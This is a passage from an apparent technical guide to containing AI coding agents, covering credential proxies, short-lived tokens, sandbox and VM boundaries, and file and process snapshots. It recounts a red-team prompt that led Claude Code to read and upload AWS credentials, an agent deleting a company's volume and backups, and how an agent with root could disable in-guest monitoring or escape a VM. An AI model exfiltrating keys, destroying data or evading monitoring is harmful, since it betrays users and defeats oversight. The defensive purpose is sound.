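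In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their company's credential injection system from inside a sandbox. Their code made an authenticated request to GitHub, but they found no key in its environment variables, in 12 common credential locations or in the headers it had prepared. Nor did a key appear when they sent requests to three sites that repeat back what they receive. The system passed all 16 security checks. This was a small test of the company's own product, and it didn't cover redirects or DNS rebinding. One service rejected the system's request because it expected the key in the web address, not in a header.

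Other services need more than a replaced header. Amazon Web Services, for example, expects a signature calculated from the client's secret key and the contents of the request, so the proxy would have to sign each request. Anthropic also suggests custom tools. The agent might call a tool to push a branch, and a program outside the sandbox would add the login and do the push. Custom tools avoid decrypting the agent's traffic, but someone has to write and secure one for each service.

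Injecting credentials through a proxy doesn't stop the agent from misusing whatever the proxy permits. If a proxy had added PocketOS's token to requests for Railway's API, the agent could have deleted the volume without finding the token first. Kenney and colleagues gave several threats a score out of 25 before and after injection. The score for keys that an agent discovers in its environment fell from 20 to 4, but the score for keys with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the difference is plausible because injection doesn't change a key's permissions.

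The proxy can restrict methods and paths, but that may not be enough to prevent deletions. Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which reading and deleting normally use the same method and address, so the proxy would have to interpret each request's body. It's usually simpler to get a token that can't delete volumes.

### Narrow tokens that expire

Docker's documentation suggests supplying the GitHub credential with `gh auth token`, a command that prints the token from the developer's own GitHub login. This is convenient, but it lets the agent do anything that token allows. GitHub also issues app tokens that last an hour, and an operator can restrict one to reading a single repository, so an attacker who copies it can do only limited harm.

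OpenAI's *Sandbox security* applies this approach to the key that connects a sandbox to the company's service. Code in the sandbox can read this key but can use it only to connect environments. The more powerful application key stays outside the sandbox.

| Arrangement | If someone copies what is in the sandbox | If the agent misuses its access |
|---|---|---|
| The user's long-lived key in the sandbox | the key works anywhere until someone revokes it | the agent can do anything the key allows |
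| The same key, injected by a proxy | the placeholder is useless elsewhere | the agent can do anything the key and the proxy allow |
| A one-hour token for one repository, in the sandbox | the token works anywhere for up to an hour, on that repository | the agent can affect only that repository |
| The same token, injected by a proxy | the placeholder is useless elsewhere | the agent can affect only that repository, within the proxy's rules |

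The last arrangement is the best where the service supports it. Long tasks may outlast a one-hour token, but the proxy can fetch a new one without involving the agent. Docker's proxy has a default refresh interval of 55 minutes for credentials that come from a command.

These limits depend on every service checking them. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway in October 2026 in which an internal system accepted a stolen credential for purposes other than the builds it was meant for. Railway revoked the credential about ten hours after the attacker first broke in. If it had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had to keep stealing new ones.

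The agent's token should also be separate from the user's. If they share one, revoking it cuts off the developer's other tools, so people may hesitate to revoke it when they need to act quickly. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain and each VM gets a token with fewer permissions. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own. Separate tokens can also make it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's in a service's logs. In the PocketOS case, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog, the API responded to the agent as it would have to an automated deployment job.

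Ganesan proposes a separate key for each agent and service, kept in secure hardware so nobody can copy it. The user would sign a statement of what the agent may do, and could approve risky actions one at a time. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, and current practice is very different. In an analysis Ganesan cites of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens.

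### Anthropic's February 2026 exercise

In the exercise mentioned earlier, where Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, the harmful instruction came through the user. A researcher on Anthropic's red team emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, which they did. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step for Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside server.

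Anthropic's safeguards in the model rely on what the user intends, and the user had supplied this instruction, so nothing looked unusual. The company's engineers think a human contractor would have followed the same script. The result shows that an operator can't count on the model to refuse, but all 25 runs used one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often Claude obeys such requests in general.

A limit on reading files would have stopped the attack at its first step. In Claude Code, the user could set:

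```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.aws"]
    }
  }
}
```

The rule under `permissions` is there for the built-in file-reading tool, which the sandbox doesn't cover.

A network allowlist with `strictAllowlist` on would also have blocked the upload. Without that setting, Claude Code would normally have asked the employee whether to allow it, and the employee already believed the prompt was legitimate.

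Both limits are worth setting. The allowlist would not have stopped an attacker who used an approved service, as in the Cowork case, and the file rule would not have protected the keys if they had also been in an environment variable. Running Claude Code under a separate account with an empty home directory and a clean environment would also have worked, because the agent would have had no cloud keys to find.

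## Choosing between a process sandbox, a container and a virtual machine

A read-only mount or network allowlist protects nothing if the agent's code can take control of the software that enforces it. In a process sandbox or a container, that software is the host's kernel. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, separates the agent's programs from the host with a substitute kernel, while a VM separates them with a guest kernel and a hypervisor.

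Anthropic uses all three approaches. Claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on the company's servers, where the main concern is protecting customers from each other. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's computer. Cowork uses a VM because its users are mostly office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

### Which code has to be free of flaws

When a program in a container opens a file, its request goes straight to the host's kernel. Namespaces and seccomp filters limit the requests it can make, but the same kernel enforces those restrictions and carries out whatever they permit. A flaw in any permitted system call may therefore give the program control of the host. gVisor's developers describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". A process sandbox has the same weakness.

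gVisor intercepts each system call before the host's kernel can act on it. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process in which the developers have rebuilt much of Linux in the Go language. If a program asks for its process ID, the Sentry answers from its own table without involving the host. If the program needs a file from the host, a companion process called the Gofer can open the file and pass it back.

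The Sentry has to make some system calls of its own, but a strict seccomp filter limits which ones. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still needs a host kernel flaw that those few calls can reach. For this reason, gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* doesn't count an attack on the Sentry alone as an escape.

In a microVM, system calls go to the guest's kernel, and the operator should assume that an attacker can take that kernel over. The attacker would then have to get past the hypervisor, which with Firecracker consists of KVM, a component of the host's Linux kernel that uses the processor's virtualization features, and Firecracker itself, a process that simulates the VM's devices. *Firecracker*, a 2020 paper by the software's developers, explains that they kept KVM but replaced QEMU, a general-purpose program with over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker had roughly 50,000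 lines when Amazon Web Services (AWS) released it.

A full VM has the same structure, with many more simulated devices.

| Boundary | What the agent's code can reach | What an attacker has to break |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox or container | every host system call that the filter allows | the host's kernel |
| gVisor | the Sentry | the Sentry, then the host's kernel through a restricted set of calls |
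| MicroVM | the guest's kernel and a few simulated devices | KVM, or Firecracker and then the filter around it |
| Full VM | the guest's kernel and many simulated devices | the hypervisor or any host program that serves a device |

Developers disagree about how much safer a VM is. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, point out that KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so a microVM that uses KVM still relies on the host's kernel. They work for Edera, whose product uses a different hypervisor. They are right, but code in a microVM can reach much less of the host's kernel than code in a container can. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure, because the code that simulates a device can be more complex than a simple system call. Someone comparing two products should therefore check what host code each one exposes, as well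 as whether it uses a VM.

None of these boundaries reliably stops side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another program's secrets from the behaviour of the processor they share. Protecting against them requires updates to the host's kernel and the processor's firmware.

### Sandlock, a process sandbox

Sandlock shows how much a process sandbox can enforce without root or a container image. Wang and Zheng divide its rules by when they can be decided. The directories a command may write to are known before it starts, so Sandlock gives these rules to Landlock and the kernel enforces them on its own. Seccomp blocks system calls that the command should never make.

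Other decisions depend on what the command does while it runs. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. Suppose the policy lets a command contact only `api.example.com`:

1. Before the command starts, Sandlock looks up the host's address and saves it.
2. The command calls `connect`, and the kernel pauses the call.
3. The supervisor copies the requested address from the command's memory and compares it with the saved one.
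4. If they match, the supervisor makes the connection on the command's behalf, using its own copy of the address.

Sandlock uses its own copy because another thread in the command could change the original after the check. Saving the address at the start also prevents DNS rebinding, but it means Sandlock can't support entries such as `*.example.com`. Sandlock refuses any call the supervisor can't check safely.

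The harness can also tighten the rules during a run. For example, `npm install` needs the network, but the tests that follow may not, so the supervisor can remove network access when it detects that the test program has started. A hostile program could avoid detection by using a different name, so Wang and Zheng treat program names as a useful signal and rely on the kernel's rules for containment.

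A developer can also divide a task into stages with different limits. The first stage might read customer records without network access, then pass a summary to a second stage that can contact an outside service but can't open the records. But Sandlock doesn't inspect what passes between the stages, so an attacker who controls the first stage can put the records in the summary.

Wang and Zheng measured the overhead of Sandlock and Docker on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor. Running `/bin/echo` took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and about 44 times as long in Docker. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

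Operations that need a decision from the supervisor are slower. A small network exchange took 55 microseconds when the supervisor checked each message, compared with 20 without a sandbox and 19 in Docker. This is unlikely to slow an agent noticeably, because each call to its model takes at least a tenth of a second.

The developers ran these tests themselves on one machine. They also ran ten checks of permitted and forbidden operations, and Sandlock handled all ten correctly. That shows the rules work as written, but not that they would withstand an attack on the supervisor or the kernel.

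### Start-up time, memory and compatibility

Start-up times are hard to compare because developers stop timing at different points. AWS reports under 125 milliseconds for a Firecracker microVM on one of its large servers. Moore and Zenla measured 381 milliseconds for Docker and 740 milliseconds more for Edera, which boots a separate kernel for each container. Wang and Zheng list about 200 milliseconds for gVisor but don't describe how they measured it.

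Preparing the image can take far longer than starting the container or virtual machine. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image wasn't yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack one layer with three Python packages. Storing the image on the machine beforehand saves much more time than replacing a microVM with a container.

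Even with a large image in place, importing one of those packages took between 2.7 and 7.3 seconds. More than half of that time was Python compiling the package's source code. Compiling the code in advance reduced import times to between 1 and 2.8 seconds.

Start-up time matters most if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command, because the agent waits each time. If one sandbox lasts for the whole session, an extra second at the start hardly matters. Hosting platforms can also restore a saved microVM instead of booting a new one, and *AQUIFER* (Hu, Li and Yang, 2026) aims to speed up that restore.

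Memory use depends more on the agent's work than on the type of isolation. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each agent's container used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at its peak. A large compilation or a web browser would need much more. Firecracker adds less than 5 megabytes per microVM, not counting the memory the operator sets aside for the guest. gVisor can take memory from the host and return it as the agent's needs change.

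| Boundary | Start-up | Memory | Main compatibility limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | about 6 ms (Sandlock) | mostly that of the command itself | must use the host's kernel |
| Container | 381 ms (Docker) | 50 to 200 MB in one set of agents | must use the host's kernel |
| gVisor | about 200 ms, method not described | grows and shrinks with use | lacks Linux features its developers haven't rebuilt |
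| Firecracker microVM | under 125 ms | under 5 MB plus the guest's memory | needs virtualization support; has no graphics |
| Full VM | usually the longest, since it boots a full system | the guest's memory plus the hypervisor's | needs virtualization support for good speed |

Reserving memory for a VM makes its speed more predictable. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a test that ran one program beside a growing number of memory-heavy programs, up to seven. The first program slowed down in ordinary containers and in gVisor as all the programs competed for the host's memory. In Firecracker, it started more slowly but then kept a steady speed because the guest already had its memory.

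gVisor's own overhead depends on the task. In the deployment described in *Caging the Agents*, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for a model, so the delay didn't matter. A coding agent that compiles a large project would feel it more.

The host machine can also rule out an option. Most cloud servers are themselves VMs, so running Firecracker in the cloud requires a provider that allows one VM inside another or rents out whole physical machines. gVisor's default mode works without virtualization support. On a Mac, a Linux microVM can't run Apple's Xcode, so an agent that builds iPhone apps needs a Seatbelt sandbox or a full macOS VM.

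### Limits inside and outside the guest

In a VM, the guest's kernel can enforce some limits on an agent, and software on the host can enforce others. Both kinds look the same to an agent working normally, but root in the guest can remove the ones the guest's kernel enforces.

| What the operator wants | Inside the guest, where root can undo it | Outside the guest |
|---|---|---|
| A folder the agent can't change | a read-only mount in the guest | the host shares the folder as read-only |
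| Access to a few websites | firewall rules in the guest | the host passes traffic only through its own proxy |
| A limit on memory | a cgroup in the guest | the host fixes the VM's total memory |
| A key the agent can't read | file permissions in the guest | the key stays on the host |

Limits inside the guest are still useful because they can stop mistakes by a non-root agent and separate processes from each other within the VM. But the limits that protect the host and the user's data should be outside the VM.

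Anthropic's engineers count six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM. Two are outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent gained root. The other four are inside it, and the engineers kept them minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection.

The proxy that checks Cowork's session token, described earlier, is one of the controls inside the VM. A proxy on the host could make a similar check if each VM had its own channel to it. Ghosh chose Firecracker partly because its vsock device, which connects guest and host directly, lets the host choose which channels to offer.

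### Why Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the VM

Claude Code's harness runs outside its sandbox and determines whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead the harness to run a command outside the sandbox. In Cowork's first version, the harness ran inside the VM as an ordinary Linux user, and no program outside the VM had the authority to make such an exception.

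Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the VM, so Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the VM. If the VM crashes now, Claude can still respond to the user and help find the problem.

Anthropic considers the effect of moving the harness from the VM to the host minimal for security, because the VM still restricts the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That seems right for the code, but the harness now handles untrusted content on the host, so a flaw in it could do more harm than it could inside the VM.

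Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. VM updates sometimes broke them, administrators found them harder to audit there, and some needed to work with a database or another program on the host. The company treats them like any other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The VM no longer restricts them, so an operator has to review each server's access to files and the network.

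Cloud platforms more often keep the harness, workspace and tools together. *Tide* (2026) describes a design that runs all three in one microVM. A cloud platform can restart a failed task in another microVM, so it has less reason to run the harness outside the microVM.

### Shared folders, clipboards and displays

A VM with no connection to its host would be of little use to a developer, but each connection gives the agent another way to affect the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs and lists the risks of its conveniences. SideKernel shares the current folder automatically, so the agent can read or destroy anything in it. When a program in the VM opens a network port, SideKernel makes that port available on the host too. This helps when testing a website, but a malicious program could use it to offer a harmful service on the developer's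 machine.

SideKernel also shares the clipboard in both directions. Prasakis lists no risk for this feature, but a password copied on the host could reach the agent, and text from the VM could replace a command the user is about to paste into a terminal. It's safer to copy in one direction only, when the user asks.

SideKernel handles files outside the shared folder better. The agent requests a particular file, and the user approves the request in a window on the host. The agent receives that file without access to the rest of the folder containing it.

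Users want network access and file sharing in a sandbox. In Prasakis's informal survey, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents currently ran them in a sandbox. Of the 33 who had ever used one, eight had trouble with networking and seven with sharing files. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's professional and university networks, so the figures don't describe developers in general. But they suggest that some people will work without a sandbox if it makes file sharing difficult.

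Simulated devices carry a different risk. Each one requires a program on the host to process data that the guest controls, and an attacker can look for flaws in that program. AWS limited the devices in Firecracker's original design to a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. A full VM may also have graphics, sound and USB devices that a coding agent never uses.

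An agent can test web pages without a simulated display by running the browser in headless mode (with no visible window) and saving screenshots to a file. If a person has to watch the agent's desktop, the operator can enable a display for that session only.

### Activity that the host's monitoring can't see

Isolating an agent from the host also hides the agent's activity from the host. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors programs and files on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor Claude's activity. It could detect only the hypervisor's process because everything else happened inside the VM.

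Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards. These logs help with investigations but don't provide live monitoring, so administrators may not notice an attack in time to stop it. gVisor is also harder to monitor because the processes inside it don't appear in the host's process list, though it has an optional feature that can detect suspicious behaviour inside the sandbox. Ordinary containers are easier to monitor because the host's kernel runs their processes directly.

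An operator can install monitoring software in the guest, but an agent with root there can turn it off or change its logs. The guest should therefore send its logs to another machine as events happen. A proxy outside the VM can also record the agent's connections, and the agent can't alter those records from the guest. The guest's log is still useful because only it shows which command opened a connection.

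### Planning for a boundary that fails

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August 2026 report's conclusion that an off-the-shelf VM couldn't contain GPT 5.6-Cyber, a cyber-capable model.

Anthropic's engineers report that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp in their products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was the allowlist proxy they built themselves. But few agents doing ordinary tasks try to attack a hypervisor, so this record is weak evidence of how well a VM would contain a capable model that did try.

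Operators should start by removing devices and connections that the task doesn't need. They should also promptly install security updates for the hypervisor, the host's kernel and the firmware. Updating only the guest doesn't protect the hypervisor, because an attacker who reaches it has usually taken over the guest already.

The host should hold nothing valuable. A developer's laptop is a poor choice for a high-risk agent, since an escape would expose the browser, SSH keys and company files. A separate machine with no personal accounts and no cloud permissions limits what the agent gains by escaping. If several customers' agents share that machine, an escape from one VM could expose the others, so the most dangerous work should run on a dedicated machine.

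Some limits should also be enforced outside the host. If the network proxy runs on the VM's host, an agent that takes over the host controls the proxy too. A firewall on separate equipment would still restrict the agent's traffic. Narrow, short-lived tokens also help because the service that issued them enforces their limits on its own computers.

### Which agents need a stronger boundary

These precautions matter most for models that can find and exploit software flaws, especially when they do security research or run unsupervised. They also matter for services that run code from many customers. Google Cloud warns in *GKE Sandbox* that untrusted code in a container may threaten the host's kernel, and it offers gVisor and microVMs as protection.

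| Agent or task | Reasonable boundary |
|---|---|
| A supervised coding agent in a familiar project | a process sandbox |
| An unattended agent in a familiar project | a container or VM around the whole harness |
| An agent that runs unfamiliar code | gVisor or a VM, with no valuable files inside |
| Agents for several customers on one host | gVisor or a separate microVM for each |
| A model with strong hacking skills | a microVM on a dedicated host, with network limits outside it |

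A process sandbox can also cover the whole harness. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, puts Claude Code's file tools and local MCP servers inside the same kind of boundary as its shell. On Linux, the list of protected project files is set when the runtime starts, so it doesn't cover the hooks in another repository that the agent downloads during the session. Anthropic advises users to review the downloaded copy afterwards.

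A developer can combine boundaries by running a process sandbox inside a VM. The inner sandbox might allow network access for one command and block it for the rest, while the VM protects the host. In an unprivileged container, Claude Code's inner sandbox needs the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting. This weakens the inner sandbox, so the outer container has to provide more of the protection.

Most coding agents are less likely to escape than to make a mistake with access the operator has already granted. Most of the real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued involved no attacker. An agent in the strongest VM can still ruin a project in a writable folder, so its operator also needs a way to restore the files.

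## How snapshots of files and machines are made

A files-only snapshot saves a machine's files but not its running processes, and a whole-state snapshot saves both. The methods for making each kind differ in what they capture and how long they take.

Whichever method the operator chooses, the agent shouldn't be able to change or delete the snapshots. Otherwise, a command that deletes the project can delete its snapshots too, just as one deletion erased both PocketOS's database and its backups.

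### Copy-on-write

The simplest snapshot is a full copy. Copying a 10-gigabyte project takes time and another 10 gigabytes of disk, even if the agent's next command changes only one line. Copy-on-write avoids this by letting two versions share their data until one of them changes, then copying only the changed part.

A filesystem divides each file into blocks, often of 4 kilobytes, and keeps an index of where they are on the disk. A copy-on-write snapshot works like this:

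1. The filesystem preserves the current index. It doesn't copy any blocks, so a large project takes about as long as a small one.
2. A program changes part of a file. The filesystem writes the new version of that block to a free place on the disk and updates the current index. The preserved index still points to the old block.
3. To roll back, the filesystem makes the preserved index current again.

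A snapshot takes up more space as the files change. The filesystem can't free a block that a snapshot still uses, so deleting a large file may free no space, and old snapshots can fill the disk. A snapshot also doesn't replace a backup on another machine, because all the versions share one disk and a disk failure destroys them together.

Copy-on-write suits agents because they change little at a time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents searched for fixes to software bugs, each step changed on average about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the file data.

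The same method works for memory, which the kernel manages in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software from NVIDIA that can duplicate a running container. The software marks all the pages as read-only and lets both containers share them. When either container first tries to write to a page, the processor raises a fault. The software then gives that container its own copy of the page and lets it continue.

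In a test with a chip-design program that used 5 gigabytes of memory, six separately loaded sessions needed 25.1 gigabytes, while six that shared memory pages needed 7.5. After each session had run checks and made edits, the totals rose to 27.9 and 12.2 gigabytes, respectively.

### Git and directory copies

Many projects already use Git, which is often enough for source code. A commit records the files that Git tracks, and a developer can return to an earlier commit or compare two commits to see which lines the agent changed.

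But Git misses a lot of what an agent can damage. It skips files listed in `.gitignore`, which often include `.env`, local databases and large data sets. It doesn't record running programs or files outside the project. It also doesn't track a new file until someone adds it, so `git reset --hard` can leave the agent's new files in place. And unless `.git` is read-only, as it is in Codex's sandbox, the agent can delete the history.

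A harness can close some of these gaps by keeping a second repository outside the workspace and making commits there from outside the sandbox. It can also force Git to include ignored files. The second repository will then contain any passwords in `.env`, so it needs the same protection as the original files. If the project contains another Git repository, Git normally records only which commit that repository was on, not its files.

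Zhong and colleagues consider Git too inefficient for tracking everything an agent can reach. Git has to scan the directory tree for changes, calculate a checksum for each changed file and store a separate copy of it.

A directory copy, such as `cp -a app app-backup`, captures every file in the project, including `.git` and the files Git ignores. If a program is writing files during the copy, the result may combine an old version of one file with a new version of another, so the harness should make the copy between commands. On Btrfs and most XFS filesystems, `cp -a --reflink=always` shares blocks with the original instead of copying them. This option fails on Ext4, the default filesystem in many Linux distributions.

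### Btrfs and ZFS snapshots

Btrfs and ZFS are filesystems built around copy-on-write. A Btrfs snapshot covers a subvolume, which is a directory tree that Btrfs manages as a unit. ZFS has a similar unit called a dataset. This command makes a read-only snapshot of a project:

`btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /work/app /snapshots/app-1`

The snapshot captures all the files at a single moment, whether or not Git tracks them. However, Btrfs snapshots are not recursive, according to the Btrfs documentation. If the project contains another subvolume, the snapshot has only an empty placeholder for it. Someone who doesn't know this may find out during a recovery that a database's files are missing. In ZFS, `zfs snapshot -r` also includes the datasets below the chosen one.

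Zhong and colleagues point out that developers have to move existing data onto one of these filesystems and decide beforehand which directories to cover. A snapshot also contains changes from every program that writes there, so a rollback may undo the developer's edits along with the agent's. Giving the agent's workspace its own subvolume largely avoids this if the developer works elsewhere during the session.

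A ZFS rollback discards everything written after the chosen snapshot, including evidence of what went wrong. An operator who wants to investigate should first take another snapshot, then clone the older one and work from the clone.

### OverlayFS layers

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, provides copy-on-write on top of an ordinary filesystem. Docker commonly uses it for containers. It combines a read-only lower directory with a writable upper directory and presents them as one tree:

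```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/work/app,upperdir=/agent/new,workdir=/agent/tmp \
  /agent/app
```

The agent works in `/agent/app`. When it opens a file, OverlayFS looks in the upper directory first and then in the lower one. When it changes a file from the lower directory, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper directory and changes the copy. When it deletes one, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper directory, which hides the original. To undo the whole session, the operator unmounts the tree and deletes the upper directory. The agent's session doesn't change the project in `/work/app`. The developer shouldn't edit the project while the overlay is mounted, because Linux doesn't define what the agent would then see.

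In *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the kernel's documentation, Brown compares this to copying the lower directory beforehand, except that OverlayFS copies each file only when it has to. It copies whole files rather than blocks, so if the agent changes one row in a 2-gigabyte database file, OverlayFS normally copies all 2 gigabytes. Opening the file for writing triggers the same copy, even if the agent changes nothing. Renaming a file from the lower directory also copies it. By default, OverlayFS can't rename a subdirectory of the lower directory, so a program like `mv` copies everything in it instead.

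One upper directory holds the combined result of every command, so the operator can undo all of them or none. To save a state partway through, the operator has to make the upper directory read-only and put a new, empty one on top. OverlayFS fixes its list of layers when it is mounted, so the operator has to unmount it and mount it again to add the new directory. Unmounting normally fails while a program has a file open there.

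Each added layer also gives OverlayFS another place to look for a file. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, creating files and reading unchanged ones became slower as snapshots accumulated. At about 50 snapshots, the list of layers exceeded the kernel's limit on the length of mount options. Newer kernels can accept layers one at a time, which should allow more layers but doesn't remove the extra lookups.

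### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, presented at the SOSP 2026 conference on operating systems, to avoid the copying and the growing stack. It covers the whole filesystem, not only the project, and leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts the agent's changes.

OverlayFS stores a changed file under the same path in the upper directory, so moving the file means moving its contents. YoloFS stores contents and paths separately, in three structures:

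- The file store holds the contents of new and changed files. Each has a number instead of a name.
- The override tree, which the kernel keeps in memory, lists the paths that differ from the original filesystem. Each entry points to a numbered file, to a location in the original filesystem, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the path.
- The journal is a file to which the kernel adds a record whenever the override tree changes.

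A shortened version of the developers' example starts with a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| What the agent does | Change to the override tree | Journal record |
|---|---|---|
| Empties `a/x` and writes new text | `a/x` points to stored file 1 | stage `a/x` as file 1 |
| Deletes `a/y` | `a/y` points to nothing | delete `a/y` |
| Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` points to stored file 1; `a/x` points to nothing | rename `a/x` to `a/y` |
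| Renames the folder `a` to `b` | `b` points to the original folder `a`, with the changes above; `a` points to nothing | rename `a` to `b` |

The agent now sees a folder `b` with two files. `b/y` contains the new text, and `b/z` is read from the original `a/z`, which YoloFS never copied. On the real disk, `a` still contains all three original files. If the user rejects the session, YoloFS clears the tree, the store and the journal.

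To take a snapshot, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and increases a counter called the generation. Suppose it takes a snapshot after the last rename and the agent then edits `b/y` again. Stored file 1 belongs to the earlier generation, so YoloFS copies it to stored file 2 and changes only the copy. The override tree now points `b/y` to file 2.

To return to the snapshot, a program outside the kernel replays the journal up to the marker and rebuilds the tree as it was, with `b/y` pointing to file 1. The kernel then installs that tree. YoloFS keeps the later records and adds a new one identifying the snapshot it returned to, so the user can still inspect the abandoned changes, and the agent can go back to them if the rollback was a mistake.

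By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command. Each journal record includes what the path pointed to before the change, so YoloFS can list a command's changes using only that command's part of the journal. The kernel uses only the current tree when it opens a file, so old snapshots don't slow down file opening. The journal and stored files stay on the disk, and YoloFS can rebuild the tree from them after a crash.

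Zhong and colleagues compared read and write speeds on a 1-gigabyte file, using 4-kilobyte requests. The table shows the difference from plain Ext4.

| Test | OverlayFS | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential reads from disk | +1% | 0% |
| Sequential reads from the memory cache | −23% | +1% |
| Sequential writes | −15% | −2% |
| Random reads from disk | 0% | −2% |
| Random reads from the memory cache | −19% | 0% |
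| Random writes | −12% | −1% |

The differences for YoloFS are small enough to be measurement noise. Those for OverlayFS are real but might not be noticeable when the agent spends most of its time waiting for a model. In a second test, closer to ordinary work, the developers built the Linux kernel and then applied a series of patches, rebuilding the kernel and taking a snapshot after each one. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS, partly because it had to be remounted for every snapshot. YoloFS was about as fast as Ext4 until the end, when it needed an extra 3.5 seconds to apply more than 100,000 files to the real disk.

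The developers measured these results themselves, on a single machine. YoloFS also adds about 2,700 lines of code to the kernel, and its current version supports only Linux 6.8 and 7.0. An operator has to trust that code as much as the rest of the kernel, so a team that already uses Btrfs or ZFS may prefer to take a snapshot between commands.

### Saving running processes with CRIU

The methods described so far save only files. That is enough if every command finishes before the harness takes a snapshot, but agents often leave a test server, a database or an interactive Python session running.

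Restoring files while a process is using them can corrupt them. Suppose a program has written 5,000 bytes to a log, and the harness restores a snapshot in which the log is 3,000 bytes long. The program still has its old position in memory, so it may write its next line at byte 5,000 and leave a gap of 2,000 empty bytes. If the harness instead replaced the log with a new file, the program may keep writing to the deleted file, and those lines will be lost. A database with recent records in memory can do worse damage by writing them over the restored data.

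Restoring only the process causes the opposite problem. An agent's Python session may return to a point before it installed a package or renamed a data file, while the disk still has the package and the file's new name. Dong and colleagues therefore argue that a snapshot has to save files and process memory at the same moment and restore them together.

The alternative is to stop every process before restoring the files, then restart the necessary ones. This is the simplest approach for most coding work, but it loses whatever the processes held in memory, which can be slow to rebuild. When Dong and colleagues restored files from a copy, restarted the agent's process and repeated its earlier commands, each rollback took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took only 4% of that time.

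CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that pauses a group of running processes and saves their memory, threads, process IDs and positions in open files to disk. It can later recreate the processes and let them continue from the same point. It doesn't save the contents of the files they use, so the harness has to pair it with a file snapshot. Restoring requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN or the narrower CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE, which the harness should hold instead of the agent. The saved memory may contain passwords and keys, so the agent shouldn't be able to read the checkpoint files.

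*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs CRIU with ZFS. To take a snapshot, the system waits for current tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes all the processes in the agent's container, saves them with CRIU, takes a ZFS snapshot and lets the processes continue. If any step fails, it treats the snapshot as invalid. To roll back, it stops the container, restores the files and only then restores the processes, so no process can run with the wrong files.

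Saving all the memory each time would be slow. CRIU can save only the pages that changed since the last checkpoint, because the kernel marks a page when a process writes to it. But after CRIU restores a process, the kernel marks all its pages as changed, so the next checkpoint saves everything again. Planarian clears those marks before the restored process runs. It also adjusts the recorded time of the old checkpoint, because CRIU would otherwise treat the restored process as an unrelated one. With 8 gigabytes of memory, these changes made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times faster.

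In tests by Planarian's developers, taking a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software building and configuration tasks. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. Planarian adds little time partly because it takes snapshots while the agent waits for its model's reply.

TimeTravelContainer duplicates running programs without saving their memory to disk. It is based on gVisor, whose substitute kernel keeps the list of processes, open files and connections in its own memory. TimeTravelContainer can duplicate these records there and let the original and the copy share the programs' memory pages. Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA used it to duplicate a running chip-design session in 1.03 seconds, while saving the design with the program's own command and loading it into a new session took 86.5 seconds. TimeTravelContainer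 needs no root access, so it is easier to use on a shared server than a system with its own kernel module.

### Whole-VM snapshots

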